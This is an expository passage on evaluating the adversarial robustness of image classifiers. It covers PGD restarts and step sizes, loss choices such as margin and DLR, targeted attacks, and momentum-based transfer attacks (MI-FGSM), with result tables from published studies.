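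Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own networks with these methods because no official versions were available. They attacked 1,000 MNIST test images at a budget of 76.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. The table gives the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly.

| Training method | No attack | 40 steps of 2.55, 1 start | 200 steps of 50, 1 start | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
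|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8 | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8 | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| Adversarial training | 98.9 | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |

The first attack uses the standard settings for MNIST, which Kannan and colleagues also used. The second changes both the number of steps and their size, so the fall from 70.6% to 39.0% is not due to more iterations alone. Forty steps of 2.55 can move a pixel value by at most 102, which is too little to cross the permitted range of 153, whereas four steps of 50 can cross it. The third attack adds only restarts, which reduced the accuracy of logit squeezing by another 34 points. Under SPSA with a single start, the accuracy of logit squeezing was 54.1%.

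The same restarts reduced the accuracy of adversarial training by 4.7 points, a small fraction of the drop for logit squeezing. This still shows that an attack with only one start overestimates robustness, even for a defence that works.

Mosbach and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the loss. They plotted it over random two-dimensional slices of the region around each image. For the two methods that take little compute, these surfaces could have many local maxima, where a gradient attack gets stuck as it does at +2 in the made-up model. They also ran PGD from 10,000 random starts on individual images and recorded the loss each run reached.

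In these tests, a loss above $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$ guarantees an adversarial example. The correct digit then has a probability below 0.1, so the nine other digits share more than 0.9 and at least one of them has more than 0.1. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starts reached this level. The network is not robust on those images, but ten restarts would usually miss these adversarial examples.

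A distorted loss surface doesn't prove that a defence is weak. An MNIST network with ALP but no other adversarial training had a local maximum at the original image itself, yet it kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack. Visualisations can suggest why an attack fails, but they show only two directions out of hundreds or thousands.

The standard settings also produced the wrong ranking on CIFAR-10, where Mosbach and colleagues used a budget of 16/255. Under ten steps of PGD, logit squeezing kept 27.0% accuracy and adversarial training 16.0%. With 400 larger steps, the accuracies fell to 7.0% and 7.6%, and with 100 restarts they fell to 1.7% and 6.7%. Adversarial training lost more than half its measured accuracy between the first two attacks but little more with restarts, so a large drop shows that the first attack was too weak but does not mean that the defence has no robustness. Mosbach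 and colleagues recommend a systematic search over step sizes and iteration counts, followed by many restarts.

### Whether Adversarial Logit Pairing adds robustness

Mosbach and colleagues confirmed that a released ALP model could fail badly. Using random target labels and a budget of 16/255, they attacked the model, which Kannan and colleagues had adapted to Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Accuracy was 31.8% after ten steps of PGD and 10.0% after 400 larger steps, and 100 restarts reduced it to 3.6%.

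They also trained networks with and without ALP, using either half clean and half adversarial images or only adversarial ones. The table gives accuracy under their strongest PGD attack on each dataset.

| Dataset | Adversarial share of training images | Without ALP | With ALP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Half | 88.2 | 89.9 |
| MNIST | All | 88.0 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Half | 7.3 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | All | 6.7 | 6.4 |
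| Tiny ImageNet | Half | 9.4 | 13.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | All | 16.3 | 16.5 |

ALP helped on all three datasets when half the training images were clean. When all the training images were adversarial, it made little difference on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and reduced accuracy on MNIST. The 0.2-point gain on Tiny ImageNet came with a 4.2-point loss on clean images.

Mosbach and colleagues concluded that ALP may add some robustness, but far less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed. With a sample of 1,000 images, the sampling error on MNIST is about 2 points either way, so the differences there could be partly chance. ALP can also distort the loss surface, so Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the gains were real or the attack was still missing adversarial examples.

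### RobNet from 7 to 1,000 steps

For many adversarially trained networks, extra PGD steps make little difference. Guo and colleagues searched for architectures that become more robust with adversarial training, and called the resulting family RobNet. They sampled 1,000 architectures and found that those with denser connections between layers tended to do better under attack.

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the best RobNet kept 58.38% accuracy under FGSM, 52.74% under 20 steps of PGD and 52.57% under 100 steps. DenseNet-121, the most robust of the existing architectures that Guo and colleagues compared, kept 54.14%, 47.93% and 47.46% under the same attacks. They also varied the number of steps from 7 to 1,000. Accuracy fell little between 500 and 1,000 steps, and the best RobNet stayed about 5 points ahead.

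This is good evidence that PGD had converged with the settings used and that RobNet's lead did not depend on stopping the attack early. It doesn't establish that the curves levelled off near the true robust accuracies, or that RobNet's true lead is as large as the measured one.

On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, one RobNet kept 37.16% accuracy under 10 PGD steps and 37.14% under 100, while ResNet-152 fell from 36.99% to 35.99%. RobNet's lead therefore grew from 0.17 to 1.15 points. A curve this flat can be hard to interpret, because PGD may have found almost every adversarial example for RobNet within ten steps, or it may have got stuck sooner than it did on ResNet-152. The accuracy figures fit both explanations, but restarts or a different attack would help to distinguish them.

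### The path of the attack

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) examined whether the path of a PGD attack reveals more than the final accuracy. Durgule used three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains grey 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing. One was trained normally, and two were trained adversarially with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale. For each network, Durgule followed a 20-step attack on 3,000 images that the network had classified correctly before the attack.

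The average loss rose and then levelled off for all three networks. It ended at similar values, 0.388 and 0.440, for the two with adversarial training. Yet at a budget of 0.2, one of them kept only 8.35% accuracy and the other kept 68.24%. Durgule concluded that similar loss curves can hide large differences in robustness.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the loss curves came from attacks with a budget of 0.1. The two networks had similar accuracies at that budget, 72.98% and 75.26%, so we would expect similar losses. The result does show that we can't judge a network's robustness at a larger budget from an attack that has levelled off at a smaller one.

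The gradient directions support Durgule's argument better. Stable gradients are a poor measure of robustness, at least for these networks, although PGD may seem to be working well when its gradients keep pointing the same way. Durgule measured this stability with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At the first step, the similarity averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, even though their accuracies under attack at 0.1 were close.

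Durgule found that the number of steps before the first wrong label separated the networks more clearly. But that measure also shows which images are never mislabeled during the 20 steps, so it partly repeats the accuracy result. The study covers only one dataset and one small architecture. Its loss curves are averages, which can level off while the attack is still making progress on some images.

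### What a plateau leaves open

A plateau in accuracy shows that an attack has stopped improving with the loss, step size and starting points it used. Running the same attack for longer is therefore unlikely to help, which supports premise 2 in a narrow sense. But the attack may have stopped at a poor local maximum while adversarial examples exist elsewhere in the permitted region. Restarts make this less likely but don't rule it out.

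Researchers still draw stronger conclusions from plateaus. In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) proposed a form of adversarial training that reuses adversarial examples from the previous pass through the training data. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 52.23% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD and 52.10% under both 500 and 1,000 steps. Increasing random starts from 1 to 20 lowered the 40-step accuracy only to 51.82%. They concluded that the attack was reaching its full strength and that the network had no gradient masking.

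A version trained for longer kept 52.97% accuracy under PGD with 40 steps and five starts, but only 49.79% under AutoAttack. Using a different loss with 40 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 50.89%, a larger drop than the first network had shown from either 960 extra steps or 19 extra starts. The gap of about 3 points between PGD and AutoAttack shows that PGD can level off while other attacks still find more adversarial examples. The gap is modest, though, and doesn't show that the defence fails.

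*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) distinguishes attacks that stop too early from attacks that get stuck. An attack in a flat region may fail even without a perturbation limit, when adversarial examples certainly exist because the attack could change the picture into an image of another class. The paper recommends changing the loss function for a stuck attack, since more iterations would not move it.

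## Target labels and the choice of loss

An attack that has levelled off may have moved towards a wrong label it can't reach within the budget, when it could have reached another wrong label by moving in a different direction. Premise 3 requires a loss that can lead to any wrong label reachable within the budget, and the usual untargeted loss doesn't always do this.

### Any wrong label or a particular one

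For an image with correct label $y$, an untargeted attack usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$. A targeted attack instead maximises $\log p_t$ for a chosen wrong label $t$.

In theory, an untargeted attack is easier than a targeted one, because any permitted image that the model labels $t$ also counts as an untargeted success. A perfect search for any wrong label would therefore succeed on every original image where a perfect search for $t$ did, and probably on others too.

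PGD is not a perfect search, however. Carlini and colleagues point out that trying every wrong label in turn can work better than one untargeted attack, because lowering the model's confidence in the correct label is not the exact reverse of raising its confidence in another. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows the difference. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

$$\nabla_x L = -\nabla_x z_y + \sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_j = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y).$$

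The difference $z_i - z_y$ is the margin of wrong label $i$ over the correct label, and the model makes a mistake when any margin is above zero. Each term in the sum is the direction that raises one margin fastest, weighted by the probability the model currently gives that label. A fairly probable label that the attack cannot reach can therefore outweigh an improbable one that it can.

A made-up model with one input shows how this can happen. The perturbation $d$ may lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and the two wrong labels, A and B, have the margins

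$$z_A - z_y = -1 + 0.5d, \qquad z_B - z_y = -4 - 5d.$$

| $d$ | Margin of A | Margin of B | Probability of correct label | Cross-entropy loss | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 0.254 | 1.372 | B |
| 0 | −1.0 | −4.0 | 0.721 | 0.327 | Correct |
| 1 | −0.5 | −9.0 | 0.622 | 0.474 | Correct |

A never overtakes the correct label, but B does for every $d$ below −0.8. At $d = 0$, the model gives A a probability of 0.265 and B only 0.013. The gradient is

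$$0.265 \times 0.5 - 0.013 \times 5 \approx 0.067.$$

B's margin changes ten times as fast as A's, but A is about twenty times as probable, so the gradient is positive and the attack moves right. B then becomes even less probable, and the gradient stays positive up to $d = 1$. There the loss is higher than at the start, but the model still predicts the correct label, and more steps would not move the attack any further. An attack that targets B instead moves left from the first step, reaches $d = -1$ and succeeds.

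A random start may also help. The untargeted gradient changes sign where

$$0.5\,e^{-1+0.5d} = 5\,e^{-4-5d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{\ln 10 - 3}{5.5} \approx -0.127.$$

With small steps, an attack succeeds from any start below that point, and those starts make up about 44% of the interval. With ten random starts, at least one would succeed 99.7% of the time. In an image with thousands of pixel values, though, the starting points that lead to the reachable label may be far rarer.

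### Gradients that vanish

The weights in the untargeted gradient add up to $1-p_y$, so the gradient shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more confident in the correct label. In exact arithmetic this would not matter to PGD under the L∞ limit, because PGD then uses only the sign of each entry. But computers usually store these numbers in single precision, which rounds very small values to zero. If the correct logit leads by 110, for example, the next label has a probability of about $10^{-48}$, which is rounded to zero and leaves the attack with no direction to follow.

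A defence can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish without changing any predictions. Multiplying all the logits by 100, for example, keeps their order but makes the model far more confident. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network, published by Atzmon and colleagues in 2019, in which almost every entry of the gradient was zero and 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

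Defensive distillation, once a prominent defence, had the same problem. It trains a network with the logits divided by a large constant and then removes the division, which makes the logits very large. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that an unmodified attack fails on such a network. When they shrank the logits before the softmax and made two other minor changes, the attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST images. The attack limited the number of pixels changed (4.7% on average) but not the size of each change.

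Targeting a label can avoid the problem without any rescaling. The gradient of a targeted attack is

$$\nabla_x \log p_t = \sum_j p_j\,\nabla_x (z_t - z_j).$$

When $p_y$ is close to 1, nearly all the weight falls on the term for the correct label, so the gradient is approximately $\nabla_x(z_t - z_y)$ and does not vanish. This fits the finding that even TGSM, a targeted version of FGSM, succeeds against defensive distillation. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports this result and attributes it to the attack having a target, not to its sophistication. A targeted attack can therefore expose one kind of gradient masking, which concerns premise 4 as well as premise 3.

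### Random, least-likely and all-label targets

Researchers choose target labels in different ways. Random targeting draws one wrong label for each image. Least-likely targeting uses the label with the lowest probability on the unaltered image. All-label targeting runs a separate attack for every wrong label and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail.

In the made-up model, the least likely label happens to be the reachable one, but on real images that label is often very different from the pictured object and hard to reach. This helps explain why the bit-plane network withstood attacks targeting the least likely label much better than untargeted PGD.

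Random targets are also easy to withstand when there are many labels. Suppose that, for every ImageNet image, allowed perturbations could produce only ten of the 999 wrong labels. True robust accuracy would be zero, but even a perfect attack on one random target per image would succeed only about 1% of the time.

How a paper scores a targeted attack also affects how robust the model appears. The targeted success rate is the share of images that receive the target label, and the correct classification rate is the share that keep the correct one. The two may not add up to 100%, because an attack may end at a third label. If an attack on 100 images produces the target label for 10, another wrong label for 30 and the correct label for 60, a paper could report that 90% of the attacks failed, although the model classified only 60% of the images correctly. The gap is small when the attack is strong.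 When Engstrom and colleagues attacked Adversarial Logit Pairing with random targets, only 0.8% of the images ended at a third label.

Engstrom and colleagues also explain that an attack is stronger if it can produce a chosen label rather than just any wrong one, but a defence is weaker if it withstands only targeted attacks, since it may fail when the attacker accepts a different mistake. Researchers usually use targeted attacks on ImageNet because some mistakes there are trivial, but that doesn't justify testing a defence only with random targets and then claiming that it is robust in general.

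### Margin losses

Another problem with cross-entropy is that a higher loss does not always mean a wrong prediction. With three classes, probabilities of 0.40 for the correct label and 0.30 for each of the others give a loss of 0.92, and the prediction is right. Probabilities of 0.48 for the correct label and 0.50 and 0.02 for the others give a lower loss of 0.73, but the prediction is wrong. An attack that found the highest possible loss could therefore still end at a correctly classified image.

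The margin loss measures the mistake directly:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y.$$

The margin loss is positive exactly when some wrong label scores higher than the correct one. It is often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, whose *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) compared many attacks and used the best of them against defensive distillation. Of the wrong labels, only the highest-scoring one affects the gradient, which doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident.

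The margin loss solves the problem of vanishing gradients, but because it follows only the highest-scoring wrong label, it can still lead an attack towards a label that is out of reach. In the made-up model, A scores higher than B for every $d$ above about −0.545, so a margin attack with small steps succeeds from only 23% of random starts, compared with 44% for cross-entropy.

Croce and Hein proposed the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the margin by another difference between logits:

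$$L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{L_{\text{margin}}}{s_1 - s_3}.$$

Here $s_k$ is the $k$-th largest logit. If the logits are 10, 6, 2 and 1 and the first belongs to the correct label, the loss is $(6-10)/(10-2) = -0.5$. Multiplying every logit by 100, or adding 100 to each, leaves the loss at −0.5. The multiplication would change the margin loss from −4 to −400. This rarely matters in practice, but Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask the gradient of the margin loss as well.

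For a chosen target $t$, they changed the denominator:

$$L_{\text{DLR},t} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_3+s_4)}.$$

With the original denominator, targeting the third most likely label on a correctly classified image would give a constant loss of −1 wherever that ranking held, so the loss would have no useful gradient.

Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks under L∞ budgets. The table shows the percentage of images still classified correctly after a version of PGD that also carries over part of its previous step. Each attack had 100 steps and five starts, so every loss used the same amount of compute. Besides familiar defences, the table includes bilateral adversarial training (a variant from 2019), the network from Atzmon and colleagues, and a network that Pang and colleagues trained in 2020 without adversarial training, using a replacement for cross-entropy. The five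 named networks are all for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 44.81 | 45.77 | 46.30 |
| Feature scattering | 66.50 | 55.27 | 54.68 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.06 | 65.76 | 48.62 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 78.94 | 40.21 | 50.03 |
| Pang and colleagues | 85.72 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Average of all 43 networks | 54.84 | 50.42 | 50.47 |

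On average, the margin and DLR losses lowered accuracy by about 4.4 points more than cross-entropy, but the last two named networks account for almost two thirds of that difference. The choice of loss matters little on most networks, but on a few it determines whether the defence appears strong or broken. Cross-entropy did best on the network with PGD adversarial training. Croce and Hein compared the best result for each loss on each network and found that the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. They therefore consider DLR the more stable choice.

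*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) likewise found that no single loss was reliable enough. The margin loss did best on average but sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Switching between cross-entropy and the margin loss during a run lowered accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average, and switching between cross-entropy and DLR lowered it by 1.39.

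The losses are also closely related. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, observe that the margin loss is the sum of the untargeted cross-entropy objective and the targeted one for the leading wrong label $m$, since $-\log p_y + \log p_m = z_m - z_y$. They propose using the difference between the probabilities instead, whose gradient is

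$$\nabla_x (p_m - p_y) = p_y\,\nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_m\,\nabla_x \log p_m.$$

This mixes the two objectives in proportions that change during the attack. Xie and colleagues tested it on 29 highly ranked networks from RobustBench and report that it consistently beat other individual attacks. But both terms vanish when $p_y$ is close to 1, so good results on these adversarially trained networks may not carry over to a defence that inflates its logits.

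### MultiTargeted

Cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR all have to decide between the wrong labels during the attack. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, removed that decision. Their MultiTargeted attack gives each restart $r$ its own wrong label $t_r$ and maximises

$$L^{(r)} = z_{t_r} - z_y.$$

The restarts target each wrong label in turn, and the attack succeeds if any restart causes a misclassification. The attack as a whole is therefore untargeted, even though each restart has a target.

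For a linear classifier, Gowal and colleagues prove that one restart per wrong label is enough to find the best perturbation. Each margin is linear in the image, so it rises in the same direction everywhere and PGD cannot get stuck at a local peak. The largest of several margins can have more than one peak, and so can the cross-entropy loss. The made-up model is linear, so two MultiTargeted runs, one for A and one for B, always break it. The guarantee also holds for a deep network that behaves linearly throughout the permitted region.

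Gowal and colleagues also generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When an adversarial example existed, ordinary PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time. It always succeeded when both wrong labels were reachable, but when only one was, it succeeded 92.39% of the time. In tests with more classes, PGD again did worse when fewer of them were reachable. A better defence should leave fewer wrong labels reachable, so an untargeted attack may overestimate the robustness of good defences more than that of bad ones.

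They then compared the attacks on real networks, giving each attack 180 runs of 1,000 steps per image. They divided MultiTargeted's runs equally among the nine wrong labels. The networks included one trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, and two MNIST networks of their own.

| Network | Tuned PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.51 | 44.05 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70 | 53.07 |
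| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 88.49 | 88.89 |
| MNIST, larger network | 91.98 | 92.96 |
| MNIST, smaller network | 74.13 | 73.56 |

MultiTargeted's gains on CIFAR-10 are about half a percentage point. They are smaller than some of the gains from changing the loss, but MultiTargeted was also compared with a stronger baseline. Gowal and colleagues had searched for the best step size, optimiser and loss for PGD, including the margin loss, while they used the same settings for every MultiTargeted attack. MultiTargeted's larger advantage was in computation. With a single restart per label, it lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks more than ordinary PGD did with hundreds of restarts.

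MultiTargeted did worse than ordinary PGD on the two larger MNIST networks. Gowal and colleagues measured how much the gradients of the logits varied around test images and found that these networks were less linear than the smaller one or the CIFAR-10 networks. Each margin could therefore have several peaks, and spending all 180 runs on one loss worked better than dividing them among nine. With nine times as many runs, MultiTargeted came close to PGD's original results on both networks.

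Targets can matter much more on defences that mislead untargeted attacks. Croce and Hein compared DLR with and without targets, using Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that reduces its step size when progress stalls. On feature scattering, the untargeted attack left 48.96% accuracy and the targeted attack left 37.29%. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, the untargeted attack left 46.03% and the targeted attack left 44.28%. The targeted version was stronger in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, but usually weaker on MNIST. The targeted attack also used more steps per image, with 900 across nine targets compared with 500 across five untargeted starts.

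Gowal and colleagues also tested MultiTargeted on two published ImageNet networks that had been trained against random targets, a standard ResNet-152 and a version with added denoising layers. The denoising version had been more robust to random targets and also looked better under ordinary untargeted PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted. The denoising layers may have prevented attacks from reaching many labels without protecting more images against the remaining ones.

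### The cost of trying every label

On CIFAR-10, an attack on all nine wrong labels with 100 steps each needs 900 gradients per image, or 9 million for the whole test set. ImageNet has 999 wrong labels per image, so the same attack would need almost 100,000 gradients for one image and about 100 million for a sample of 1,000. Testers can drop an image as soon as the attack succeeds on one target, but the images that seem robust, which matter most, still need the full number of gradients.

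Researchers usually target only the wrong labels with the highest logits on the unaltered image. Gowal and colleagues found that two such labels were enough to beat ordinary PGD with the same amount of computation on three ImageNet networks, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Croce and Hein used nine, which lowered one ImageNet network's accuracy at 4/255 to 27.7%, compared with 32.0% under untargeted DLR. Even nine targets can require a lot of computation as part of a larger test. Xie and colleagues report that AutoAttack, which includes them, often takes longer to run than the model took to train.

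The shortcut works only if the reachable labels are among the most probable ones at the start. In the made-up model, an attack on only the most probable wrong label would target A and fail. On ImageNet, an attack on the nine most probable wrong labels leaves the other 990 untargeted, so it only partly supports premise 3.

Premise 3 is much easier to support on CIFAR-10. Researchers can target all nine wrong labels with a loss based on logits, and add untargeted runs with cross-entropy and a margin loss in case the network is far from linear. If accuracy hardly falls below the original PGD result, the choice of loss probably did not cause the original attack to miss many adversarial examples.

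## MI-FGSM and why its adversarial examples transfer

More iterations and a better loss strengthen an attack on the model whose gradients it uses. But a transfer attack has to fool a different model, and fitting the source model very closely can make it less effective. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) set out to solve this problem in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. On the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, ten steps of I-FGSM fooled the network on all 1,000 test images, while FGSM left more than a quarter of them correctly classified. But when they tested both attacks on networks other than the source, FGSM had the higher success rate for 22 of the 24 pairs of source and target.

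Dong and colleagues describe this in terms of underfitting and overfitting. FGSM underfits the source model because it treats the loss as linear across the whole perturbation budget, which is a poor approximation for large changes. I-FGSM overfits the source model because each step follows the best local direction for that one network, so the attack can end at a peak of the loss that other networks don't share.

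The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) takes small steps and chooses each direction using all the gradients so far. Momentum, an old idea in optimisation, uses a running sum of past gradients to help a search get past small humps and through narrow valleys.

### The algorithm

The attack needs a budget $\varepsilon$, a number of steps $T$ and a decay factor $\mu$. It starts at the original image with an empty sum of gradients:

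$$\alpha = \frac{\varepsilon}{T}, \qquad g_0 = 0, \qquad x^0 = x.$$

It then repeats two updates $T$ times:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

The first update divides the gradient at the current image by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and adds the result to $\mu$ times the old running sum of gradients. The second update moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction of the sign of the new running sum. Since $T$ steps of $\varepsilon/T$ add up to at most $\varepsilon$, the attack stays within the budget and needs clipping only to keep the image valid.

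Writing $n_s$ for the normalised gradient at step $s$, the sum is

$$g_{t+1} = \sum_{s=0}^{t} \mu^{\,t-s}\, n_s.$$

With $\mu = 0$, the attack uses only the newest gradient and is the same as I-FGSM. With $\mu = 1$, the usual setting, all gradients count equally. With $\mu = 0.5$, after ten steps, the first gradient counts 1/512 as much as the tenth.

Dong and colleagues normalise the gradient because its size varies a lot between steps. It usually grows as the model's confidence in the correct label falls, so without normalisation a few late gradients could outweigh all the early ones. Normalisation cannot restore a gradient that the computer has already rounded to zero.

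Suppose the normalised gradient for one pixel value is 0.6, then −0.4, then 0.3:

| Step | Gradient | I-FGSM moves | Sum, μ = 1 | MI-FGSM moves, μ = 1 | Sum, μ = 0.5 | MI-FGSM moves, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | + | 0.6 | + | 0.6 | + |
| 2 | −0.4 | − | 0.2 | + | −0.1 | − |
| 3 | 0.3 | + | 0.5 | + | 0.25 | + |

If the budget is 15 and each step is 5, I-FGSM ends 5 above the original value and MI-FGSM with $\mu = 1$ ends 15 above it, at the limit. With $\mu = 0.5$, the first gradient's contribution to the sum shrinks too fast to change the result.

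In a real network, the third gradient would differ between the attacks, because they would have reached different images by then. The normalised entries would also be far smaller than in the example, since their absolute values must add up to 1 over the 268,203 colour values of a 299-by-299 image. The smaller scale doesn't affect the steps, which depend only on the sign of each sum.

For a targeted attack, the loss uses the target label $y^*$ in place of the correct one, and the attack steps downhill:

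$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t,y^*)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^t,y^*)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

### Several source models at once

An image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one. Dong and colleagues therefore also ran MI-FGSM on ensembles of source models. They averaged the logits $z^{(k)}$ of $K$ models, with weights $w_k$ that add up to 1, and computed a single cross-entropy loss from the result:

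$$z(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, z^{(k)}(x).$$

An attacker could also average the models' probabilities or losses instead of their logits. Dong and colleagues compared all three methods by attacking three ordinarily trained networks and testing the examples on a fourth. With MI-FGSM and averaged logits, the fourth network misclassified between 69.6% and 87.9% of the examples, depending on which network was held out. The range was 67.0% to 83.3% for averaged probabilities and 65.2% to 81.9% for averaged losses. Averaging logits also produced the examples that transferred best with FGSM and I-FGSM, for every held-out network.

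"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" suggests that averaging logits helps because they carry finer detail than probabilities. The gradients point to a more specific reason. Suppose an attacker uses two equally weighted source models and there are two classes. The correct logit leads by 8 in the first model, and the two logits are equal in the second. If the attacker averages the losses, the second model's logit difference gets about 1,500 times as much weight in the gradient as the first's, because the first model is so confident that its loss hardly changes. Averaging the probabilities gives a ratio of about 750. Averaging the logits gives both models equal weight, so the attack keeps working on the confident model instead of pushing the other one further into a mistake.

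### The ImageNet experiments

Dong and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, that all seven of their networks classified correctly. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. The iterative attacks took ten steps, with $\mu = 1$ for MI-FGSM.

Four of the networks had ordinary training, and the other three had ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made on other, fixed models to the training data. This prepares a network specifically for transfer attacks. The table gives the success rates of untargeted attacks with Inception v3 as the source model. Since every network classified all the original pictures correctly, a success rate of 48.8% means an accuracy of 51.2% on the adversarial examples.

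| Target | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 itself (white-box) | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| Ensemble-trained Inception v3, version 1 | 11.3 | 7.5 | 15.1 |
| Ensemble-trained Inception v3, version 2 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 |
| Ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 7.8 |

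Adding momentum to I-FGSM more than doubled its success rate against the three other ordinary networks without weakening the white-box attack. This increase is far larger than the sampling error of about 3 percentage points. Against the ensemble-trained networks, MI-FGSM roughly doubled I-FGSM's very low success rates. It fooled the last network in the table on 37 more of the 1,000 images than I-FGSM did.

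The source model mattered about as much as the attack. When Dong and colleagues made the examples on the ordinary Inception-ResNet v2, MI-FGSM fooled the ensemble-trained version of that architecture 15.7% of the time, twice as often as when they used Inception v3 as the source.

They then used six source models with averaged logits and held out one ensemble-trained network each time as the target. With 20 steps, MI-FGSM reached success rates of 37.6% and 40.3% on the two versions of Inception v3 and 23.3% on Inception-ResNet v2. I-FGSM reached 18.6%, 18.7% and 9.9%, now better than FGSM in all three cases. Overfitting to the source seems to matter less when an example has to fool six networks at once. But the six models included the other two ensemble-trained networks, so the attacker had models with the same kind of training as the target. Someone attacking an unknown defence might not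 have these.

Targeted examples rarely transferred. Even with a budget of 48 and six source models, targeted MI-FGSM produced the chosen label for 11.4% to 17.6% of images on held-out ordinary networks and for less than 1% on ensemble-trained ones. It succeeded almost every time on the source models.

MI-FGSM also won both the untargeted and targeted attack contests in the adversarial examples competition at the NIPS 2017 conference. The organisers supplied 5,000 pictures and perturbation budgets from 4 to 16, and ran every team's adversarial examples against every submitted defence. This was a more demanding test than one where the attack's inventors choose the target models. But the winning entries combined momentum with several source models, so the result doesn't show how much momentum contributed. The untargeted entry averaged the logits of eight networks, four of which had some form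 of adversarial training.

### Why the examples transfer

Dong and colleagues attribute the transfer mainly to stable update directions, which they say help the attack escape loss peaks specific to the source model. As evidence, they measured the cosine similarity between successive updates on Inception v3 and found it higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM.

This result was almost certain in advance. With $\mu = 1$, the sum after ten steps contains all nine gradients from the sum after nine steps, plus one more. Even if the ten normalised gradients had the same length and were all perpendicular, the two sums would have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{9/10} \approx 0.95$. The measurement confirms that momentum steadies the attack, but it doesn't show that this steadiness makes the examples transfer.

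Their test of the decay factor is more informative. They varied $\mu$ from 0 to 2 and found that transfer improved up to about 1 and then declined. At $\mu = 2$, the first gradient still outweighs all the later ones combined at the tenth step, so the attack mostly keeps moving in FGSM's direction. As $\mu$ grows further, MI-FGSM turns into FGSM in small steps, which has perfectly stable directions but transfers worse, so stability can help only up to a point. MI-FGSM seems to do well because it lies between the two older attacks, averaging over several gradients while still responding to new ones.

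Momentum doesn't always get an attack past a poor peak. In the made-up one-pixel model used earlier for PGD, the loss has a harmless peak at a change of +2, a dip at −3 and adversarial examples below about −5.5. Starting from the original image, ten steps of 0.8 with momentum overshoot the peak to +4, swing back and end at +0.8 without causing a mistake. Starting from +7.5 with steps of 1, momentum carries the attack across the dip to an adversarial example at the thirteenth step, while PGD from the same point gets stuck at +2.

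Dong and colleagues offer a second explanation, which they did not test. Steadier update directions make the total perturbation larger in the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes), and a larger perturbation may transfer better. In the one-pixel example, I-FGSM used a third of the budget and MI-FGSM used all of it.

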